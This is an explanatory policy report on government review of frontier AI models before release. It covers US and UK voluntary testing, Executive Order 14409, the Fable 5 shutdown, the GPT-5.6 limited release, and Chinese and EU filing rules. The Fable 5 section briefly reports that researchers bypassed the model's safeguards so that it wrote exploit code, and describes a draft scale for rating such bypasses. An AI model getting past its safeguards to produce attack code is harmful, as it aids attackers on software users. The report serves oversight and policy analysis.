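# Government review of AI models before release: timing, staffing and scope

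## What review before release means and why its timing is hard

In pre-deployment review, a government body examines an AI model before its developer releases it to outside users. This resembles a medicines regulator's review of a drug before a company may sell it, but a drug takes years to develop, while the leading AI developers each release a new top model roughly every two months. Review of AI models in the United States and Britain has so far been mostly voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) do the testing.

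The models at issue are frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) gave an early and influential definition of the term: highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. They chose the word "could" because many of the precautions they proposed come before anyone knows what a new model can do. They conceded that their wording was too loose for a regulator to use, and suggested the amount of computing power used in training as a first rough test.

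### From training to general release

A developer first trains a model on a very large body of text, usually by having it predict the next fragment of a word. This produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and to refuse some requests. Employees then use it inside the company. This stage already carries some risk because, as Anderljung and colleagues point out, a thief can steal the weights before any release. The developer may next release the model to chosen organisations, and then to the public through an app or an API (an interface that lets other companies' software call the model). In both cases the model stays on computers the developer controls. Some developers also publish weights, as OpenAI did with two smaller models in August 2025, and anyone can then copy, run and alter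 the model.

Developers do not always go through these stages in order or at the same speed. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a group of companies that used it to find and fix flaws in their software, and said it had no plan to release that model to the public. Two months later it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group. Anthropic described these as the same underlying model with different safeguards. When a Fable user asks about certain topics, a weaker model answers instead. By contrast, OpenAI put GPT-6.2 into its work app, coding tool and API on a single day, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026).

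A new version of a model may have weights trained from scratch, old weights trained a little further, or the same weights with changes to the safeguards, the tools the model can use, or the time it spends on a problem before answering. Many such changes come without a new version number. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that the company cut the thinking time of GPT-5.2 in January 2026, cut it again in early February, and a day later restored one setting that it had lowered by accident. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content. A reviewer who examined either model at launch would have seen something slightly different from what users later had.

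### Three powers a government can hold

Governments can hold quite different powers over a release, and a hypothetical case helps distinguish them. Suppose a company called Halden finishes a model called Kestrel on 1 March and plans to release it on 1 April. Halden has failed to notice that Kestrel, given the right tools, can break into the software that runs hospital equipment.

The weakest power a government can have is the right to be notified of a release. Halden sends the government a notice with the release date and a summary of its own tests, which found nothing alarming. Officials read the notice, and Halden releases its model, Kestrel, on 1 April. The government now has a record of who released what, and knows whom to call if a hospital reports an attack.

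A right to test gives the government an access window, a fixed period before release in which its reviewers can use the model. They start on 1 March and find the hospital problem in the third week. If the government has no power to stop the release, the reviewers can only inform Halden, which may add a safeguard, postpone the release, or go ahead on 1 April anyway. If the right to test comes with a power to stop, they can order Halden to wait, but they have to do so before the window closes.

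Approval is the strongest power. Under it, Halden may not lawfully release Kestrel until the government has decided in its favour. If the reviewers are still working on 1 April, Kestrel stays inside the company.

The last two arrangements can look alike on paper, since under both the government can block a dangerous model. They differ in who bears the cost of a slow reviewer. Under an access window with a power to stop, slowness lets the model out, whatever its faults. Under approval, slowness keeps it in, however harmless it is. (A law can soften either result with a default rule, which fixes what happens when time runs out.)

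If access is voluntary, reviewers may get no time with a model before its release. In September 2026 Anthropic reportedly left UK AISI out of pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1, the first time it had done so with one of its models (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). A government request can also work much like an order. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners in June 2026 because the US government asked it to, and Engadget headlined the wider release in July *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*.

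### Release dates against review lengths

The dates below cover two developers' main models over about a year. Each is the day the first outside users got access, even where general release came later.

| Developer | Model | First outside release | Days since previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 29 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 84 |
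| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 | 26 June 2026 (limited; general on 9 July) | 64 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 (limited at first) | 69 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 75 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 (limited) | 61 |
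| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | 63 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 84 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 69 |

The median gap is 69 days. It would be shorter if the count included the smaller and more specialised models, such as GPT-5.3-Codex in February, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in April and May, and two GPT-6.1 models in the autumn.

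A US executive order of June 2026 asks companies to voluntarily give 30 days' notice, according to Engadget. A 30-day review would fit inside every gap in the table except the shortest, but a 90-day review would be longer than all of them. A 300-day review, a length seen in the stricter kinds of medical device review, would span several generations of models. If OpenAI had submitted GPT-5.2 for such a review on the day it released the model, the decision would have come on 7 October 2026, a month after the debut of GPT-6 Astra.

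A 90-day review would not necessarily slow the pace of releases. If the reviewers can handle several models at once, and the developer keeps working on the next model while it waits, new models would still arrive about 69 days apart, though each would arrive later. At OpenAI's average of one main model every 62 days, a 300-day review of each would mean about five OpenAI models were under review at any given time. The pace would drop if the government had too few reviewers to work on that many at once.

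A government review that runs alongside a developer's own pre-release testing delays the release only by the number of days it outlasts that testing. The developer's testing can take a while. OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety testing after concluding that the model's hacking ability might reach the level the company calls "critical", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

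Starting the review earlier, while the developer is still finishing the model, could help, but reviewers may then test a version that is never released. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that after early testers complained about GPT-6.2, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux replied that the company had made substantial changes in the last three to four days before launch and that some reviewers had probably missed them. Sottiaux was answering bad reviews and had a reason to stress the changes, and it is unclear whether any of them affected safety. Still, a government that had begun testing a month before launch would have had to decide whether its findings still held for the released model.

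### The case for and against

The main argument for review before release is that some harms cannot be undone afterwards. Published weights are the clearest case, because no regulator can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them, but within a week users had posted them on several websites, as Anderljung and colleagues recount. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, as the o4-mini case shows, so the argument for reviewing such a model depends on what people might do with it in the first days or weeks. If they used it to steal a database, for example, withdrawing the model would not undo the theft. Time before general release also helps defenders. OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra to businesses at first so that they could deal with vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's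 *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

The case against review before release starts with the harm done by delay. When OpenAI held back GPT-5.6, it argued in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer networks. Delay is also harder to justify when there is foreign competition. A government can hold back only the developers within its reach, and if a rival abroad releases a comparable model in the meantime, the delay has added little safety. The tests may also be too weak to justify the wait. Anderljung and colleagues, who favour regulation, say it is nearly impossible to test for everything a general-purpose model might do. They add that a model's abilities can grow after release, as users find better ways of prompting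 it, train it further on their own data or connect it to new tools.

The weakness of current tests is a strong argument against treating approval as a certificate of safety, but a much weaker one against a short search for the worst problems, which is worth having even if it misses some. If a model's abilities grow after release, a single review beforehand is not enough, however long it lasts. This is why Anderljung and colleagues also wanted developers to repeat their risk assessments when important new information comes in. The strength of the competition argument depends on how far behind the foreign rival is. A lead of several months leaves room for a 30-day review but may not leave room for a 300-day one.

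### What has happened since 2023

*Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023, had contributors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as from universities and research institutes. It proposed that governments set safety standards, require developers to register and report, and enforce compliance, possibly by requiring licences to release frontier models or even to develop them. OpenAI was calling for licences at the time. Lawmakers mostly chose milder rules, as described in *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of US state bills and international rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS. California's governor vetoed a strict bill, S.B. 1047, in 2024. The laws passed in California, New York and Illinois mainly require developers to publish a safety framework, assess the risks of their models and reduce them. Legislators removed a requirement for outside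 evaluation from the California and New York drafts, but Illinois kept its requirement.

Mythos Preview revived the idea of review before release. The model's reported ability to find thousands of software flaws on its own led the White House to consider an order that would put the most capable models through a government process before release, and one official spoke of releasing them only after they had been "proven safe". The order that followed in June 2026, Executive Order 14409, created a voluntary scheme. CAISI meanwhile added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the companies that had agreed to let it test models before release. The government can also restrict models without a licensing law. On 12 June it used export controls to bar foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their release, and Anthropic responded by cutting off all customers. Anthropic began restoring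 some US organisations' access to Mythos on 26 June, and the government lifted the ban on both models at the end of the month.

### Timing, staffing and scope

Whoever designs a review has to decide when the review period starts, what can pause it, and what happens if it ends before the review is finished. Staffing limits these timing choices, because a 30-day deadline is unlikely to be met if the office has enough experts for one model and four arrive in the same month. The designer also has to decide the scope, meaning which models, and which changes to existing models, need review. Reviewing every update, down to a change in thinking time, would soon create more work than any plausible staff could do, but reviewing only wholly new models would miss many of the changes made between them.

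Most systems of product review deal with this by sorting products into risk classes and giving the lower classes a lighter review or none. If the strict track takes 300 days and the light track 30, a developer gains nine months by getting its model onto the light one, and an overworked reviewer has reasons not to object. The result may be underclassification, the placing of a product in a lower risk class than its risk warrants, by mistake or on purpose. This could easily happen with AI models, because developers pick their own version numbers and could present the same model as a minor update ("6.3") or a major one ("7"). A single set of weights can also be released under two names. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two such versions, one open to everybody and the other only to organisations that Anthropic has vetted. A regulator would have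 to decide whether to classify the weights or the safeguards around them, and in the second case how much to trust safeguards that the developer can change quickly.

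## Voluntary government testing in the United States and Britain

CAISI and UK AISI can test a model before release only if its developer lets them. CAISI gets access through written agreements. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reports that CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. NIST, the federal standards agency that houses CAISI, announced the May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

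Under the agreements, CAISI can examine models before and after release. Developers often provide a version with reduced safeguards or none, because evaluators learn little about whether a model can write attack code if it refuses to try. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can happen on classified systems. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, or about two a month since the first agreements. NIST appears to have included assessments of released models in that count, so the number of pre-deployment reviews is probably lower.

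Britain set up UK AISI after the first international AI safety summit in 2023. In late 2024, UK AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published their findings. Both governments also helped test the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 before its launch in June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

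Little public information exists on how long testers get. NIST gave no durations for CAISI's evaluations. Anthropic wrote that Fable was tested for thousands of hours in the weeks before launch, but that total covers American and British officials, private firms and its own staff. The best-known figures date from April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to assess new models. Some had less than a week to test o3, compared with six months for GPT-4 before its release in 2023. The report concerned OpenAI's testing in general, and government testers may have had more or less time. If they had a similar amount, the 30 days that the White House asked for in 2026 were a large increase.

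### Executive Order 14409, step by step

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, which handles electronic intelligence) and the cyber-defence agency CISA in charge of designing a process for the most capable models. They must consult the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the head of NIST, but the order does not mention CAISI.

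The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to build the process. It starts with a classified benchmark that tests a model's advanced hacking abilities. The agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model has reached it, after consulting other security and science officials. A developer can ask for this decision while the model is still in development.

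The benchmark measures only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be designated if it were mediocre at hacking. CAISI could still examine such a model under its separate agreements.

The developer of a covered model can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose these outside organisations, which get the model early partly so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The order does not set the length of the partner stage or a date for public release. It also does not specify whether officials can extend the 30 days, or what they can do if they find something alarming on the last day. Participation is voluntary, and the order creates no power to block a release.

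The 30-day period ends when the model is released to organisations outside the government, as a Reuters report carried by ARY News as *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* correctly described. Many other reports, including JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026), wrongly said it ends at public release. The two releases can be weeks apart. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to its first partners on 26 June 2026 and to the public on 9 July. If the government had taken a full 30 days before the partner release, it would have received the model on 27 May, 43 days before the public did. On the mistaken reading, it would have received the model on 9 June and had only 17 days to test it before the partners got access.

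The May draft of the order allowed a longer period. Trump had planned to sign it on 21 May but postponed, saying that he disliked "certain aspects" of it. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a comparison of the two versions by the lobbying firm BGR, the draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed to cut this to 14. Some accounts instead give the draft's limit as a range of 14 to 90 days, probably by combining these two figures. The signed order's limit of 30 days is much closer to what the industry wanted.

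The section on frontier models ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. But the disclaimer applies only to that section, and a later provision leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after the signing.

### The Fable 5 shutdown

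Anthropic received the export control directive against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, three days after the models' release. The directive covered foreign nationals wherever they were, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Export controls restrict which goods and technologies may go to foreigners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known US use of such controls for this purpose. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

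The letter did not explain the government's concern in any detail, and Anthropic said that day that it had received only verbal evidence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave a fuller account. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Several, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the same exploit code, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If this is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they could not already get elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in calling the flaw minor, but it named the models it used, so anyone with Amazon's report could check the comparison.

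Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stops the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding requests. CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5 returned to users the next day, so the outage lasted 19 days for most users, the figure press accounts usually give.

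US officials had helped to attack Fable's safeguards before the launch, and Anthropic had warned when it released the model that perfect resistance to such bypasses was probably impossible. The discovery of one should have surprised nobody. It led to a shutdown partly because the government and the developers had never agreed how serious a bypass must be to justify one. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a bypass on four things:

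- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it makes possible
- how little effort it takes to use
- how easily other people could find it

The Amazon technique would score low on the first of these if Anthropic's comparison holds. Such a scale would also help reviewers before release, because they must make the same judgement whenever a tester breaks a safeguard in the last week of an access window.

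The legal tool was also a poor fit for the problem, because the rule restricted access by nationality and the company could not tell Americans from other users. Americans therefore lost access to a model they were allowed to use. As *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points out, businesses that had built on Fable 5 learned that the government could cut off an important supplier without published criteria or a defined process for restoring access.

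If the bypass had been as dangerous as officials feared, requiring written reasons and a hearing first would have left it open to attackers for days. A law could instead let the government suspend a model at once and then require officials to give their reasons within, say, three days. Anthropic said on the day of the directive that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as it did so through a transparent statutory process grounded in technical facts.

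### The restricted release of GPT-5.6

Before GPT-5.6 launched, two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to release the model only to a small group of partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. According to The Information, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff about the limited release on 24 June and said it was the best path to a wide one.

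The preview opened on 26 June to around 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reported on 8 July that the White House had cleared the model after technical testing and talks with OpenAI's executives. OpenAI released it to everyone the next day, 13 days after the preview began.

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 below the level of hacking ability it calls critical. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not assemble a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI accepted that such thresholds cannot capture every way of using a model, which it gave as one reason for releasing GPT-5.6 in phases. But Altman publicly called the limited preview "bad news" and said OpenAI had been planning an open launch. The government had published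 no threshold, so outsiders could not tell whether it disagreed with OpenAI's assessment or wanted more time.

The request did much less damage than the directive had done two weeks earlier. Hardly anyone had built anything on GPT-5.6 yet, so few people lost a tool they relied on. Some partners could also use the model while the others waited. The request's weakness was that it had no set timetable. De Mooy notes that nobody had defined when the government's time began, what would justify an extension or what would happen when the time ran out. OpenAI said only that it expected to release the model more widely "in the coming weeks". The 13 days were simply how long testing and negotiation took in this case, so they give the next developer little basis for planning.

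### The unpublished framework

Both episodes took place while the agencies were still designing the process that the order called for. They finished by the 1 August deadline, an official confirmed to CBS News (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it. In August, White House staff went through the document with invited companies, including Nvidia. Only companies that take part will get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported the same on 13 October.

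The order requires secrecy only for the benchmark. There is a good case for that, since developers could use a published hacking test to train a model to score below the threshold, and attackers might learn from it too. The case for hiding the rest is much weaker. De Mooy compares the framework with the export rules for encryption, under which the government kept its assessment methods classified but published the key lengths that made a product subject to controls, so companies could work out their obligations in advance. Developers could similarly plan around a published maximum review time, and attackers would probably gain little from knowing it.

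The public may also learn less from CAISI than it used to. De Mooy writes that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. Lawmakers in Congress have introduced several bills on frontier AI and attacked the administration's approach as "ad-hoc", according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026).

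Critics charge that the voluntary scheme is a licensing system in all but name. Adam Conner, who also wrote the October article, makes this case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank. Conner concedes that no single step amounts to a licence, but argues that together the steps do, because the government now sets the standards, helps to choose who gets a model early and decides when the public may have it. On this view, the Fable directive was an implicit threat to every later developer, and OpenAI had it in mind when it agreed to the limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later.

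Conner worries most about favouritism. Under secret rules, a president could give one party's national committee early access to a powerful model and deny it to the other, or hold back a model to help a rival company in which the president's family had invested. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Defense Department's attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk", which made it harder to see the Fable directive as a purely technical judgement. Conner accepts that the directive may have been legitimate, but calls for disclosure, court review and a role for Congress whenever the government restricts a model.

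The administration's answer rests largely on the text of the order, which disclaims any mandatory licensing and invites voluntary participation. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI also described its own limits as voluntary, and contrasted them with the order to Anthropic. The White House declined to comment to Axios on its plan to keep the framework private. However, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick undercut the administration's position when the controls on Fable 5 ended. He wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, in a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

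The administration is right that the scheme is not licensing in law. De Mooy, who is also critical of the scheme, notes that an executive order cannot create new penalties unless it enforces powers that Congress has already granted. In practice, the critics are right that developers are unlikely to refuse a request, because they could face export controls if they did. The scheme is also worse than a licence in one respect, because a developer that cooperates still cannot be sure that the matter is settled. A licence normally lets its holder go ahead, but Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 three days after launch even though it had let US officials test the model beforehand.

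### Which government tests first

On 25 September, news outlets reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. Anthropic had already left the institute out of the pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. The White House wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners, according to a Reuters report in the Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan (2026) quoted the justification "Because they're American companies" in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

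The June order left room for this dispute because it gives the US government access before "other trusted partners" without saying whether an allied government can be one of them. Axios reported in August that this was still unclear. If UK AISI counts as a trusted partner, the order provides for it to test after the US government. The security argument also has some force, because a model that can find flaws in US government software becomes more dangerous as more people get access to it before the flaws are fixed. But that argument is weaker for a small government institute that has tested earlier models under confidentiality than it would be for a long list of companies.

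Testing in sequence also takes more time. If each government takes 30 days, simultaneous reviews last 30 days, while consecutive reviews last 60, most of the roughly 69 days between main model releases at OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer in a hurry would probably release its model as soon as the American review ended. UK AISI would then be testing a model that customers were already using, too late for its findings to affect the launch.

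On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed the request, so that American developers could again give UK AISI early access without going against the administration. Neither the White House nor the two companies immediately commented, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). British testing before release still depends on the voluntary cooperation of American companies, and for at least 16 days it also depended on the White House.

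### Changes since October

Much of the US activity has since moved to a new White House task force on AI. On 9 October the task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. The Straits Times took this as a sign that Trump's resistance to binding requirements was weakening. The task force adopted its charter the following week, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*.

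CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its staff have begun reporting informally to a White House office, which has raised concerns about the center's independence, according to *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by PBS News. White House offices asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. If those offices also supervise the people who measure what a model can do, developers will find it harder to tell a technical finding from a political one.

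On 3 December the leaders of the task force and of the AI companies agreed on deadlines for four goals in their nonbinding accord. One goal is to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Outside auditors could ease the timing problem if they start while a model is still in training, well before any government testing window opens. But if the developers choose and pay the auditors, government testers will still have to check their findings.

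## Compulsory filing in China and the European Union

Developers in the United States and Britain can still refuse a government test, at least on paper. The law in China and the European Union (EU) requires developers to file with the government. In China, a new public chatbot is supposed to stay offline until the regulator has tested it and issued a filing number. In the EU, a developer submits documents and can release its model the same day.

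### One chatbot's route through the Chinese system

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), set the country's filing requirement in its *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), known in English as the Interim Measures for generative AI. The Measures took effect on 15 August 2023 and cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, but not research or a company's internal use. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes all typical chatbots.

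The Measures borrow their filing procedure from a 2022 rule on recommendation algorithms, under which a company files within ten working days after its service starts. But the CAC built a second, much stricter procedure for generative AI. The pseudonymous writer Bit Wise learned of it from Chinese lawyers in 2024 and describes it in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*.

*生成式人工智能服务合规备案指南*, a guide for applicants by Cui (崔), Fan (范) and colleagues, describes the process for a Beijing company that has trained its own chatbot and wants to open it to the public. The company telephones the city's CAC office, fills in a form about the model and waits its turn. Officials then call it in for a test at their office and give it the filing form only if the model passes. Some of the waiting therefore happens before there is an application to count.

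The company must then supply a safety assessment, a user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords (the usual advice is at least 10,000) and a set of test questions. The assessment follows a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), which lists 31 types of risk. At least 90% of the model's sampled answers must contain none of these risks. The model must refuse plainly extreme questions and answer all others, so a developer cannot pass by making it refuse everything. Tech Jacks Solutions, a commercial website, says the test has more than 2,000 questions, including at least 500 that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer.

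The city office checks the documents and tests the chatbot through accounts that the company provides. Guangdong province asks for 20 accounts, half of them without safety filters, so that its testers can see how the model responds without them. If the chatbot fails, the company adjusts it and resubmits. If it passes, the file goes to the national CAC, which tests the model again and consults the industry ministry and the police. A company that fails at this stage has to start a new filing, according to the Guangzhou municipal government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*. The guide gives no deadline for either review.

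Scholars disagree about whether this system is registration or licensing. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who wrote that many companies now merely register their assessments, and Matt Sheehan, who argued that regulators run a licensing regime by withholding acceptance until a model satisfies them. The lawyers' accounts of repeated testing support Sheehan. One lawyer remarked that a company cannot really fail, since it can always change the model and try again, but some companies may repeat this process for a long time. The Chinese filing is in effect an approval with no deadline for the reviewer, and a slow review keeps the product off the market. Bit Wise suggests that some developers respond by launching abroad first or by selling only to businesses.

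China's enforcement has gaps. In 2025 officials in Jiangsu province found 50 websites and 42 apps that offered generative AI without having filed, and gave them a deadline to file. Shanghai opened penalty cases against three websites that had restored their AI features after officials ordered them removed.

### How many services have filed, and how long they waited

The CAC publishes the number of services that complete the process. It also counts registrations, a lighter procedure for applications that use somebody else's filed model.

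| Period | Services filed nationally | Applications registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 64 | – |
| 2024 | 238 | 105 (all up to the end of 2024) |
| 2025 | 446 | 330 |
| January to October 2026 | 497 | 520 |
| Total | 1,245 | 955 |

Completed filings for generative AI services in China rose from about 20 a month in 2024 to 37 in 2025 and 50 in 2026. The totals come from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of 20 November. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* gives the figures for 2024, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives those for 2025. The remaining figures are calculated by subtraction.

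The best official figure on waiting times comes from Beijing, which said in February 2026 that it had cut the average filing time from four months to two by giving each company individual guidance (*The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). Two months is slightly less than the 69-day median gap between main model releases at OpenAI and Anthropic, and four months is almost twice that gap. But the city was reporting on its own performance, and it is unclear whether the average includes the wait for the form or the national review. The Beijing municipal government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity and Industrial* (2026) also puts the city's share of the country's filed models at only about 30%. Tech Jacks Solutions gives longer times, three to six months for a filing and two to three for a registration, but doesn't explain how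 it arrived at them.

Local governments lengthen the queue by paying companies to file models. Cui and colleagues list dozens of subsidies tied to filing, many worth between 500,000 and 1 million yuan per model or company. A company may therefore file a model that it has no urgent plan to launch, and national reviewers still have to examine it.

Apple launched Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, in the United States in October 2024. The service completed its Chinese filing 21 months later, in July 2026, along with six other services that run on phones, according to Sina's *上线在即？Apple智能完成生成式人工智能服务备案* (2026). Without knowing when Apple applied, one cannot tell how much of that time was review and how much was Apple's own preparation or its search for Chinese partners.

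### The lighter track and updated models

A company that calls an already filed model through an API, without altering it, only has to register its application with the local CAC office. It does not need a safety assessment report, but it still has to submit blocked keywords, test questions and test accounts, and the local office tests the service. A company that fine-tunes the filed model (trains it a little further on its own data) has to go through the full filing. According to Cui and colleagues, applicants commonly make the mistake of thinking that registration is enough for a fine-tuned model.

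Local registrations are growing faster than national filings. In September and October 2025, 73 services completed a filing and 35 applications registered. In the same two months of 2026, there were 133 filings and 224 registrations. If all 955 registered applications had needed a full filing, the national reviewers would have had to clear about 77% more cases. That is an upper limit on the work saved, because many small applications might never have been released if they had needed a full filing.

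It is much less certain whether the lighter track shortened the queue. One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was struggling with the volume and was considering full review for high-risk models only. Filings have more than doubled since then, so registration has at most slowed the growth of the national workload. The CAC does not publish how many companies apply, give up or are still waiting, so rising completions could mean that the backlog is shrinking or that applications are rising even faster. Beijing's shorter waits are the best sign that the queue has shortened, but the city attributed them to the guidance it gives companies, not to the lighter track.

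The rules on updates are also vague. Cui and colleagues say that a major change to a filed service requires a change filing, and that skipping it counts as a false filing, but they give no test for what is major. The national standard lists retesting after an update as a measure developers may adopt, and the safety assessment must cover how the developer handles updates. In September and October 2026 the CAC recorded a single changed filing, when its list had more than 1,100 services. Chinese developers surely changed more than one of them in those two months, so most updates must pass without a published review. One change that went through the process, reported by Yicai in November, extended Apple Intelligence to tablets and laptops. A regulator can notice a change in the devices covered much more easily than a change in a model's weights.

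### Notification and the Model Report in Europe

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. It has separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or individual calculations. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. CSIS notes that the threshold is lower than those in the American state bills.

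A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Companies reserve computing power well in advance and usually know before training ends that they will cross the threshold, so the notice can arrive months before release. However, the notice only has to show that the model meets the threshold, so officials learn little about what the model can do.

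The developer must also test the model, reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but the duties also apply to developers that don't sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

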